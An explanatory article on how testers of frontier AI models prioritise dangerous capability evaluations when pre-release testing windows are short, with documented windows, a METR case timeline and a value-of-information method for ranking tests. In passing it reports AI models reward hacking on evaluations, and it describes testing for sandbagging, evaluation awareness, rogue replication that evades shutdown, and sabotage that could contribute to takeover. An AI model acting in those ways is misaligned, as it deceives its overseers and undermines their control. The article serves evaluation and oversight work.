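# How to prioritise dangerous capability evaluations when the testing window is short

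## What is tested before release, and how many days testers get

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that would help someone cause serious harm, or let the model cause it alone. A tester might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment, break into a simulated company network, or speed up the training of another model. These tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Their developers test them before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and independent groups often test them too.

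Test results inform the decision whether to release the model as it stands, add safeguards first, or hold it back. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to the model and that decision. Publicly documented windows since late 2024 have ranged from three days to about four weeks.

Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Other tests look at how it tends to behave, or how well its refusals and filters withstand attack. The same few people often do all three kinds of testing in the same few days.

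### Threats, domains and thresholds

Testing starts from a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to serious harm, including who acts, with what help, and with what result. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, mainly uses two. In the first, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, so dangerous systems arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In the second, called "rogue replication", a system acquires the money and computers it needs to run, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down.

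Developers group threat models into domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes radiological and nuclear information in its biological and chemical domain, and has a machine learning research domain similar to OpenAI's AI self-improvement domain. It also covers harmful manipulation and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue aims of their own.

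Within each domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as High in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known severe threat. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but was below High in self-improvement.

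Anthropic draws a similar line in biology and chemistry between "CB-1", help with known weapons, and "CB-2", help with novel ones. It judged its Mythos 5 model to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. A rushed measurement can matter more when a model is close to a threshold.

No one can test directly whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so testers use proxies. One OpenAI test has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find. OpenAI sets the warning level at 80%, the score reached by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, testers ask for a helpful-only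 model, a version trained without refusals, which some developers and testers call "railfree".

Two standard measures of a test used this way are its sensitivity, which is the chance that it flags a model above the threshold, and its false positive rate, which is the chance that it flags a model below the threshold. Some quick tests, called rule-out tests, are designed only for high sensitivity. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test easily, so a failure suggests the danger is absent. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses will probably not guide a novice through the work. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, so a model that passes needs a slower test.

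### Who runs the tests

The developer does most of the testing and has the most time for it. It has all the checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and can start testing long before the model is finished. It also has staff, computing power and internal tools that outsiders lack.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, appear often in system cards. Among independent groups, METR focuses on autonomy and AI research, SecureBio on biology, Irregular on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research on deception and sabotage by the model.

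Outsiders generally need the developer's permission to test a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic on earlier models.

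### Where the days go

Testers first need access to the model, usually through an account on an API, which lets their software send prompts to the model and receive its output. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a railfree version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers), a guide to setting up the model in OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire.

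Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, would class most of that as black-box access: the tester can send prompts and read outputs, even from a helpful-only model, but cannot look inside the model. Grey-box access adds some internal readings, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the tester examine and alter everything. Deeper access allows stronger tests but increases the risk of leaks.

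Testers then have to set up the model. Many important tests are agentic tasks, which the model carries out by itself over many steps with tools. For these it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long job. A scaffold built for one model may work badly with the next. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, the API lacked a setting that METR's scaffold normally used, so each action used more tokens (word fragments). METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had ever used.

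Trial runs then show which tasks are broken. METR read failed runs by an early checkpoint of Codex-Max and found that some tasks were ambiguous, or assumed tools that the model did not have. The effect on its headline number was noticeable. That number is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. To find it METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take, then has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes. With t for the length of a task and h for the horizon, the curve has the form

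p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. For Codex-Max, h came out at 2 hours 42 minutes. Without seven problematic tasks it was 3 hours 28 minutes.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Testers can never be sure they have finished, because a better prompt or scaffold might exist. When METR tested Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, much worse than with METR's own scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

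The full runs come next. METR's suite for Codex-Max had 170 tasks, ranging from very short software actions to open-ended research problems. Some single runs take more than a day. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser. The browser build turned out to lack some of the released version's protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

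Testers also need to read what the model did, partly to catch reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 Codex-Max runs as suspicious, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A testing window too short for this check could therefore have produced a figure more than an hour too high.

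Transcripts can also reveal whether a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). METR looked for sandbagging in 81 Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning. The monitor flagged seven, but all seven proved to be false alarms on manual review. METR called the sample very limited and hoped to examine reasoning from all its main runs in future.

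Testing the finished model for a week cannot settle some questions, such as whether training rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. For these, outside testers rely on developer assurances, which are the developer's statements about a model or its training that the testers have not checked. METR asked OpenAI for a set of these assurances and assumed the answers were true for its assessment.

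Writing the report also takes time, and can involve the developer's lawyers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood the review to cover only confidential material, and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

### The windows on record

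On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had been tested for six months two years earlier. The Financial Times' sources also complained that testing had fewer resources. OpenAI had promised specialised misuse tests, with custom data and extra training of the model, but had run them only on older and weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then continued to develop them.

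OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No standard required extra training of the model as part of a test. OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods.

Later disclosures support the report's claim that testing time has shrunk, but they give less support to its sharp contrast between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later model, o3. Outside testing of o3 lasted 15 days by one published count and three weeks by another. Both are longer than "just days", though other testers may have had less time than METR. The GPT-4 figure may not be comparable, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch but did not state how long they had the model.

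Those details come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. It was compiled with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected, and miclchen asks readers who need certainty to consult the originals. For GPT-4.5, Longterm Wiki holds a copy of METR's own report, which dates access to a week before release. The entries for the newest OpenAI models come from OpenAI and from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

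| Model and release | Tester | Access | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch | Not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | 6 days, to 9 September | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | Not stated | miclchen; Longterm Wiki |
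| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks; preliminary results 1 August | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | Less than a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | First checkpoint 4 November, final one 7 November | Draft report 14 November | METR |
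| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated separately | 8 days, from 13 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | Included at least 2 to 3 days of attack testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated separately | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated separately | 8 days, 2 to 9 April, on two checkpoints | miclchen |
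| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research (deception tests) | High-throughput access for 2 days | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None before release | Ticong |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | From 26 October | Preliminary findings 30 October; final report 13 November | SecureBio |

Testers may have access to a model for more days than they spend testing it, and the sources do not always separate the two. METR received o1-preview nine days before its launch and stopped testing after six days. Access can also be restricted. Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days but could send requests in bulk on only two of them, which matters a great deal to a tester who wants thousands of runs. Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but its testing window was shorter than that and it gave no formal assessment.

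The recorded testing windows vary widely by tester and model, and they have not shortened steadily since 2023. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and later three weeks with GPT-5, and SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. miclchen's list is selective because it includes only models with a published testing duration, and many developers publish none. Its only Google entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro.

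A few days of testing can still be useful. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. It reported that an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. However, testers can catch a large and visible safeguard failure like the early variant's far sooner than they can establish the upper limit of a model's ability.

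### Eleven days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published an unusually precise timeline of its work on Codex-Max. It got access to an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. The next day it got a second way to access the same checkpoint, with visible reasoning but without zero data retention (an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of what testers send). METR also sent OpenAI its questions about the model's training and use that day.

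METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, day 4. OpenAI answered the most important questions on day 7. METR did not learn until 11 November, day 8, that this second checkpoint was to count as the final one. On day 9 it learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November, day 11.

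| Counted from | Calendar days to the draft | Business days to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| First access, 4 November | 11 | 9 |
| Arrival of the final checkpoint, 7 November | 8 | 6 |
| Confirmation that it was final, 11 November | 4 | 4 |
| Notice of the possible bug, 12 November | 3 | 3 |

*Both the first and the last day count.*

METR said the evaluation took place over two weeks. But the results in its report date from after the bug notice, except where the report plainly refers to an early checkpoint. Any of these later results in the 14 November draft came from at most three days of running tests and reading the output.

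METR could use the first eight days to get its scaffold working, find broken tasks and read early transcripts, and the published report draws on some of that work. METR also drew on the trend across earlier models when it judged the risk low. But a reader who saw only "two weeks" would think METR had spent several times longer than it did measuring a version of the model that it knew was final and could trust to be free of the bug. Most published testing windows come without a day-by-day account, so outsiders can't make the same correction.

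### The 20-business-day standard

Two documents set an adequate testing window at a minimum of 20 business days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes this minimum as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", in an appendix passage quoted by miclchen. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, describes it as "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel.

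Neither wording is absolute. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 business days, but the language quoted from the appendix is weaker. AEF-1's sentence concerns substantially novel systems, so it may not apply to Codex-Max, which METR regarded as an incremental improvement on GPT-5.

Among the recent cases, METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to 20 business days (four calendar weeks), with 17 from the first checkpoint to preliminary results. The count passes 20 only if it runs to the day of release, and miclchen notes that the public record doesn't show whether METR still had access by then. SecureBio had 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report, but had the updated versions for only the last six. Testers of Codex-Max had nine business days from first access to draft, and six with the final checkpoint.

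Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use public benchmarks, shared collections of prompts and basic attacks to get a rough idea of a model's capabilities. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model, or repeat tests that failed. Without this work, elicitation tends to be shallow, so testers are more likely to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative). A longer window would also reduce false alarms, since testers could check whether a surprising result recurs before reporting it.

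The argument rests on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts. Nobody has compared what matched teams find when given the same model for one week and for four weeks. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so more days mean more expert hours. Doubling the staff for a short window could recover some of the loss, but it would not shorten runs that take 29 hours.

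Individual cases fit the claim fairly well. METR did not finish its scaffold comparison for Codex-Max. UK AISI did not complete its agentic tests of whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, and said that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis. However, UK AISI did use a newly developed test on Astra, built around attacks on open-source software. Testers can design a new evaluation before they get access, in which case the window only needs to be long enough to run it.

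### Why windows are short

The most obvious reason for a short testing window is the release date. Developers earn nothing from an unreleased model, and their competitors are releasing their own. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Charnock and colleagues list convenience for release deadlines as one benefit of a short window for developers. Testers may also get little warning. miclchen quotes a passage in which Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

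Developers also continue training and safety work until close to launch, so the version that most deserves testing exists for only a few days beforehand. Testers who start earlier get more days, but with a version that won't be released. Charnock and colleagues concede that this weakens the case for a long window, since a model may change so much over 20 business days that the early results no longer describe it. Testing can also cause changes. OpenAI altered GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in response to SecureBio's first findings, and SecureBio then had new versions to assess with a week left before its final report.

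Outside testing requires the developer's staff to set up accounts, answer technical questions, prepare special versions of the model and review the report, and the people who can do this are often busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and common standards, so that developers and testers spend less of the testing window negotiating terms.

Security risks make each day of tester access harder to provide. A helpful-only model would assist anyone who stole it, and a malicious evaluator could use one in a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Precautions become stricter as the capability being tested increases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Charnock and colleagues think most of these risks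 can be managed with methods other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access logs, and interfaces that allow deep tests without handing over the model.

Those measures would make a longer testing window easier and safer to offer, but the developer would still choose the launch date unless a law or a binding commitment imposed a waiting period.

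## Choosing which threat models to test first

A week is too short to test every domain properly. The most useful rule for choosing is that a test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. If a developer will add the same safeguards whatever the score, the score won't affect how safe the release is.

Decision theorists call this the value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) credits the concept to Howard's 1966 work and describes it as the extra utility an agent can obtain by observing something. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally.

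Firms do not always act on evaluation results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) covers five months of one firm's deployment, in which evaluation findings arrived every two weeks but the production system changed only three times. This suggests the firm lacked the capacity to fix problems more than it lacked information, although it may instead have bundled its changes into a few updates. Engineers also have little time to fix problems in the last week before a launch. A finding they have no time to act on matters only if the developer is willing to delay or restrict the release.

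In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise testers to name the decision that depends on a test before building the test. In their example, a decision-maker must allow or block an AI system that might help software developers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker cares only about insider attacks in one jurisdiction over the next year, which rules out many tests. Insiders can already program and know something of the network, so tests of general programming or of scouting a target from outside are not a priority. The ability to move from machine to machine inside the network while running malicious code still needs a test. Gekker and colleagues base their advice on their own experience building evaluations and leave experimental validation to future work.

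### What a test is worth

Applying the rule takes a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the model is above the capability threshold, and L the expected harm if the developer releases such a model without precautions. Let C be the downside of the precautions, measured in the same units as L. The precautions might include a delay, filters that block some legitimate users, or restricted access. For now, assume that they prevent all of the harm in L. As before, s is the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate.

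Without a test, the developer expects to lose pL by releasing the model as it stands, or C by taking precautions. The sensible default is therefore to release the model if p is below C/L and to take precautions if p is above it.

Where release is the default, only a positive result changes anything. With probability p·s the test catches a dangerous model, and the developer pays C instead of suffering L. With probability (1 − p)·f it flags a harmless model, and the developer wastes C. The value of the test is

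V = p·s·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C

Where precaution is the default, only a negative result changes anything. With probability (1 − p)(1 − f) the test correctly clears a harmless model, which saves C. With probability p(1 − s) it misses a dangerous one, and the developer drops precautions that it needed. The value is then

V = (1 − p)(1 − f)·C − p(1 − s)(L − C)

If either formula gives a negative number, the developer would do better to ignore the result, so the test is worth zero.

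The two formulas agree at p = C/L, where a test is most valuable. With L = 100, C = 10, s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the value peaks at 5.4 when p is 10%. It falls to zero when p drops to about 1.6%, because the expected harm from false alarms then offsets the expected benefit of true ones. It also reaches zero when p rises to 25%, because the risk of a missed danger is then too high for a clean result to justify dropping the precautions.

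Evaluators can rank tests by dividing each one's value by the days it takes, leaving out any that cannot finish before the decision. Because a test can't be split to fill leftover days, it also helps to compare a few complete plans. If something other than days is scarcest, such as expert time or fast access to the model, evaluators can divide by that instead.

### A five-day example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has five days and four possible tests, each for a different threat. In all four, L = 100, C = 10 and f = 0.1, so release is the default when p is below 10%.

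| Test | p | s | Days | Default | Value | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1 | Release | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.7 | 2 | Release | 4.12 | 2.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.7 | 3 | Precaution | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | Release | 1.30 | 0.26 |

Test B gains 0.08 × 0.7 × 90 = 5.04 from true alarms and loses 0.92 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.92 to false ones, for a net gain of 4.12.

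Test C is worth nothing as a quick test, even though the model is more likely than not to be dangerous there. Because danger is that likely, the developer should already be taking precautions, and a negative result would not justify dropping them. Doing so would, on average, save 3.6 by clearing harmless models and lose 16.2 by missing dangerous ones. The test would need a sensitivity above about 93% to be worth anything.

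Tests A and B together take three days. Neither of the other tests fits into the remaining two days, but the tester can use that time to improve elicitation for B. If this raises B's sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 without changing the false positive rate, it adds 0.08 × 0.2 × 90 = 1.44 to the plan's value. The whole plan is then worth 5.84, compared with 1.30 for spending all five days on D.

### Questions that stand in for the numbers

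Testers rarely have figures like these, but they can ask questions that show which way each quantity leans.

Severity is one factor in choosing which threat models to test first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the biological results as indicators for both.

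Severity also depends on who is using the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that before testers start, they should state their assumptions about the attacker, including skill, prior knowledge and money. A model that adds little to a state weapons programme might help a novice a great deal, and the two cases need different tests.

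Tests are most valuable when p is near C/L, so a domain where the last model came close to a threshold deserves more time than one where it was far below. Some developers build a margin into their tests for this reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers, which are pass marks set below the real threshold. Because developers can't run evaluations constantly, a buffer gives them time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

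Testing priorities can change quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the Astra model, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. After such a finding, precaution becomes the default, so another quick test of the same capability is worth little. The remaining time is better spent testing whether the safeguards work, or running a test thorough enough to rule out the capability.

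The size of the capability jump also affects p. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk partly because its time horizon was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. METR also found no changes relevant to its two threat models in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend. A tester who learns of either should raise p in every domain, including those where the previous model did badly.

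A test result can change less when safeguards against the threat are already in place. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will maintain or strengthen its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including filters and access controls, so finding no dangerous capability in a test for known weapons would change little. A test for novel weapons could change more, because Anthropic plans to extend the protections to a wider set of uses for that threat.

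Safeguards may also prevent only a share e of the harm, in which case L − C in the release-default formula becomes eL − C. With e = 0.8, the two-day version of Test B is worth 3.00 instead of 4.12. A tester who doubts the safeguards therefore has a reason to test them before measuring the model's ability more precisely.

A test is worth less if another tester has already covered the domain. Suppose someone else has run a test as good as B and found nothing. If the two tests make mistakes independently, the clean result lowers p from 8% to about 2.8%, and B is then worth about 0.80 to the second tester. If both tests share a blind spot, repeating B is worth even less. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a developer's internal results helps outside evaluators find such blind spots, so it makes sense to ask for those results on the first day. Some overlap is still useful. Gekker and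 colleagues point out that a capable model can fail a test because of a hidden assumption about how to solve it, and a differently built test can catch that.

The choice of which threat models to test first depends partly on whether the developer can undo the release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it, add filters, or block particular users. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and those users can also remove the safeguards or train the model further.

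In the example, if the developer of a hosted model could stop the harm halfway, L would fall to 50 and B's value to 1.32. With an open-weight release, L stays at its full value. C may also rise, because filters no longer work and the developer may have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. Open models may also be capable enough to matter. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

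A model can cause harm before its public release, so testing just before release may be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) listed three routes to harm: outsiders steal the model, staff misuse it, or the model pursues unintended goals while working inside the company. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. If the model is already writing code for its developer, the developer must decide now how closely to monitor it. A test that informs this decision should run before an equally valuable test that informs only the launch.

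Testers must also choose which abilities to test within each threat model. Gekker and colleagues favour those that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, solve the hardest part of the work, or allow attacks on a much larger scale. A high score on a step that most attackers can already manage is weak evidence that the model is above the threshold.

### Other ways to order the tests

Starting with the threat that could do the most harm is a simple rule that is hard for a developer to manipulate in its own favour. It also guards against spending a week on likely but minor harms. Estimates of harm can differ between threats by factors of a thousand, so it may be reasonable to order the tests mainly by severity.

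If the harm behind Test A were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer would take precautions by default. The test would then be worth 2.88 for one day's work and would move ahead of B. But if the harm were 10,000, the test would be worth nothing, because missing a dangerous model would be so harmful that the developer should take precautions whatever the result of a test with 70% sensitivity. Extreme severity can therefore be a reason to take precautions without waiting for a test.

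A tester might instead start where uncertainty is greatest. A new kind of model, or a domain that nobody has examined, may hold surprises that a familiar domain does not, and the results will probably be useful for later models too. But uncertainty about a capability is greatest when p is 50%, while a test is most valuable when p is C/L. These are the same only if precautions cost half as much as the harm. The uncertainty that matters is whether p is above or below C/L. With the numbers in the example, a test with 70% sensitivity is worth nothing at p = 50%, because the developer should take precautions whatever the result.

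Testers who cover only the best-known threats will probably miss dangers that emerge elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues recommend varied tests to guard against surprising differential progress, where a model improves much faster in one area than in others. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that focusing narrowly on advanced misuse can lead to overemphasis on specialised thresholds and neglect of harms from current models. They want discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption included as well.

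Testing more threat models makes each test shallower. At p = 8%, the invented test has some value at any sensitivity above about 13%, so even a rough check is worthwhile. At p = 2%, it needs a sensitivity above 54%. Broad, shallow testing therefore works best across domains where the model might plausibly be near a threshold. Gekker and colleagues reject both extremes because neither one excellent test nor many poor ones will usually settle much.

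Studying one domain in depth avoids repeated setup. A tester who moves to a new domain needs new tasks, experts and software, while another day in the same domain improves the measurement. Testing in depth can also change the result. In a 2026 study, UK AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent could use changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. In the example, two more days on B are worth 0.72 a day, more than A or D. But the tester learns nothing about the other domains. That is acceptable for a specialist such as SecureBio if other groups cover them, but not for a developer responsible for the whole release.

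### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows p or L. Experts can disagree about both by a factor of ten or more, and a developer in a hurry can always choose a low p. Writing the guesses down before testing starts helps a little, because others can then challenge them. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Gekker and colleagues similarly want the capability threshold agreed at the design stage, to avoid arguments about it after the results are in.

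Testers can also try other guesses and check whether the order changes. The table below compares running A and B, with two extra days on B, to running only D.

| Guesses | A, B and extra days on B | D only |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 5.84 | 1.30 |
| B's p is 0.04, not 0.08 | 2.56 | 1.30 |
| D's p is 0.10, not 0.05 | 5.84 | 3.60 |
| Both changes | 2.56 | 3.60 |

The preferred plan is still the best choice if either estimate is wrong, but not if both are. If the tester finds both mistakes plausible, an hour spent improving the estimates could be more useful than an hour of testing. If only one seems plausible, the tester can stop debating the exact numbers.

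Test A's value is much more fragile. It is only 0.28 when p is 2%, and it falls to zero when p is 1%.

A ranking gives no days to threats that nobody has thought of, because they have no p or L. The practical answer is to set aside some time for open-ended probing before dividing the rest among the ranked threats. Raman and colleagues recommend extensive open-ended red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of tasks, to find risks that the existing literature does not cover. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes teams of cyber and AI specialists who probe a model freely, in addition to more than 80 automated cyber tests. AISI says this gives a better picture of what a sophisticated attacker could do.

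In the five-day example, replacing Test A with a day of probing would lose only 0.28, though no formula can show that one day is the right amount. Cyber specialists are more likely to find an unexpected cyber ability than a danger in a field that none of them knows, so it helps to include people from outside the domains already on the list. If they find nothing, that can't be treated like a clean result on a measured test, because the sensitivity of probing is unknown.

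### What testers and governments have chosen

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one of the clearest public accounts of what a tester left out. METR examined AI research automation and rogue replication, but not misuse, persuasion, the model's alignment, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

METR also dropped general "lab sabotage", in which a model undermines the work of the company that built it. METR had assessed this threat for GPT-5 and still thought it valuable to address. But deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover had become increasingly difficult, and METR thought a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. In the terms used above, the available tests offered too little sensitivity for the effort, though METR did not claim that p or L was low.

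The omission matters because METR acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to an AI takeover even if a model had neither of the capabilities METR tested. METR did cover one part of the threat, tampering with evidence, but relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that it did not depend on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

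Developers also favour threats that they can measure. OpenAI tracks a domain most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It puts threats that don't meet these criteria into "Research Categories" for further study, which in the 2025 framework include sandbagging, nuclear and radiological threats, and autonomous replication. METR's work on rogue replication therefore covered a threat that OpenAI did not track as closely.

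Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research. It reasons that this work probably suits current models, is easier to assess than other fields, and could by itself make all the other threats arrive sooner.

For a single release, it makes sense to prioritise the threats that existing tests can detect, since a test that cannot detect a danger is useless. But if every tester does this for every release, the threats that are hardest to measure will stay untested. Someone has to develop tests for them between releases, when there is more time.

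Laws can add threat models to the list. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which links its practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU Code of Practice while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three domains OpenAI tracks most closely.

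UK AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government body is best placed to address. Its research agenda lists cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can be used for good or harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. This list is much broader than OpenAI's three domains, but it describes a research programme and does not commit UK AISI to testing every model in all six areas.

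The United States has moved towards testing one domain, cybersecurity, in depth. By May 2026 the government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models' cyber capabilities are above the threshold. Developers of those models can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to other trusted partners. That is about 20 business days, so cybersecurity could get the full window that the EU Code recommends. The order sets up no equivalent process for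 biology or AI research.

Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the administration settled the details of the tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

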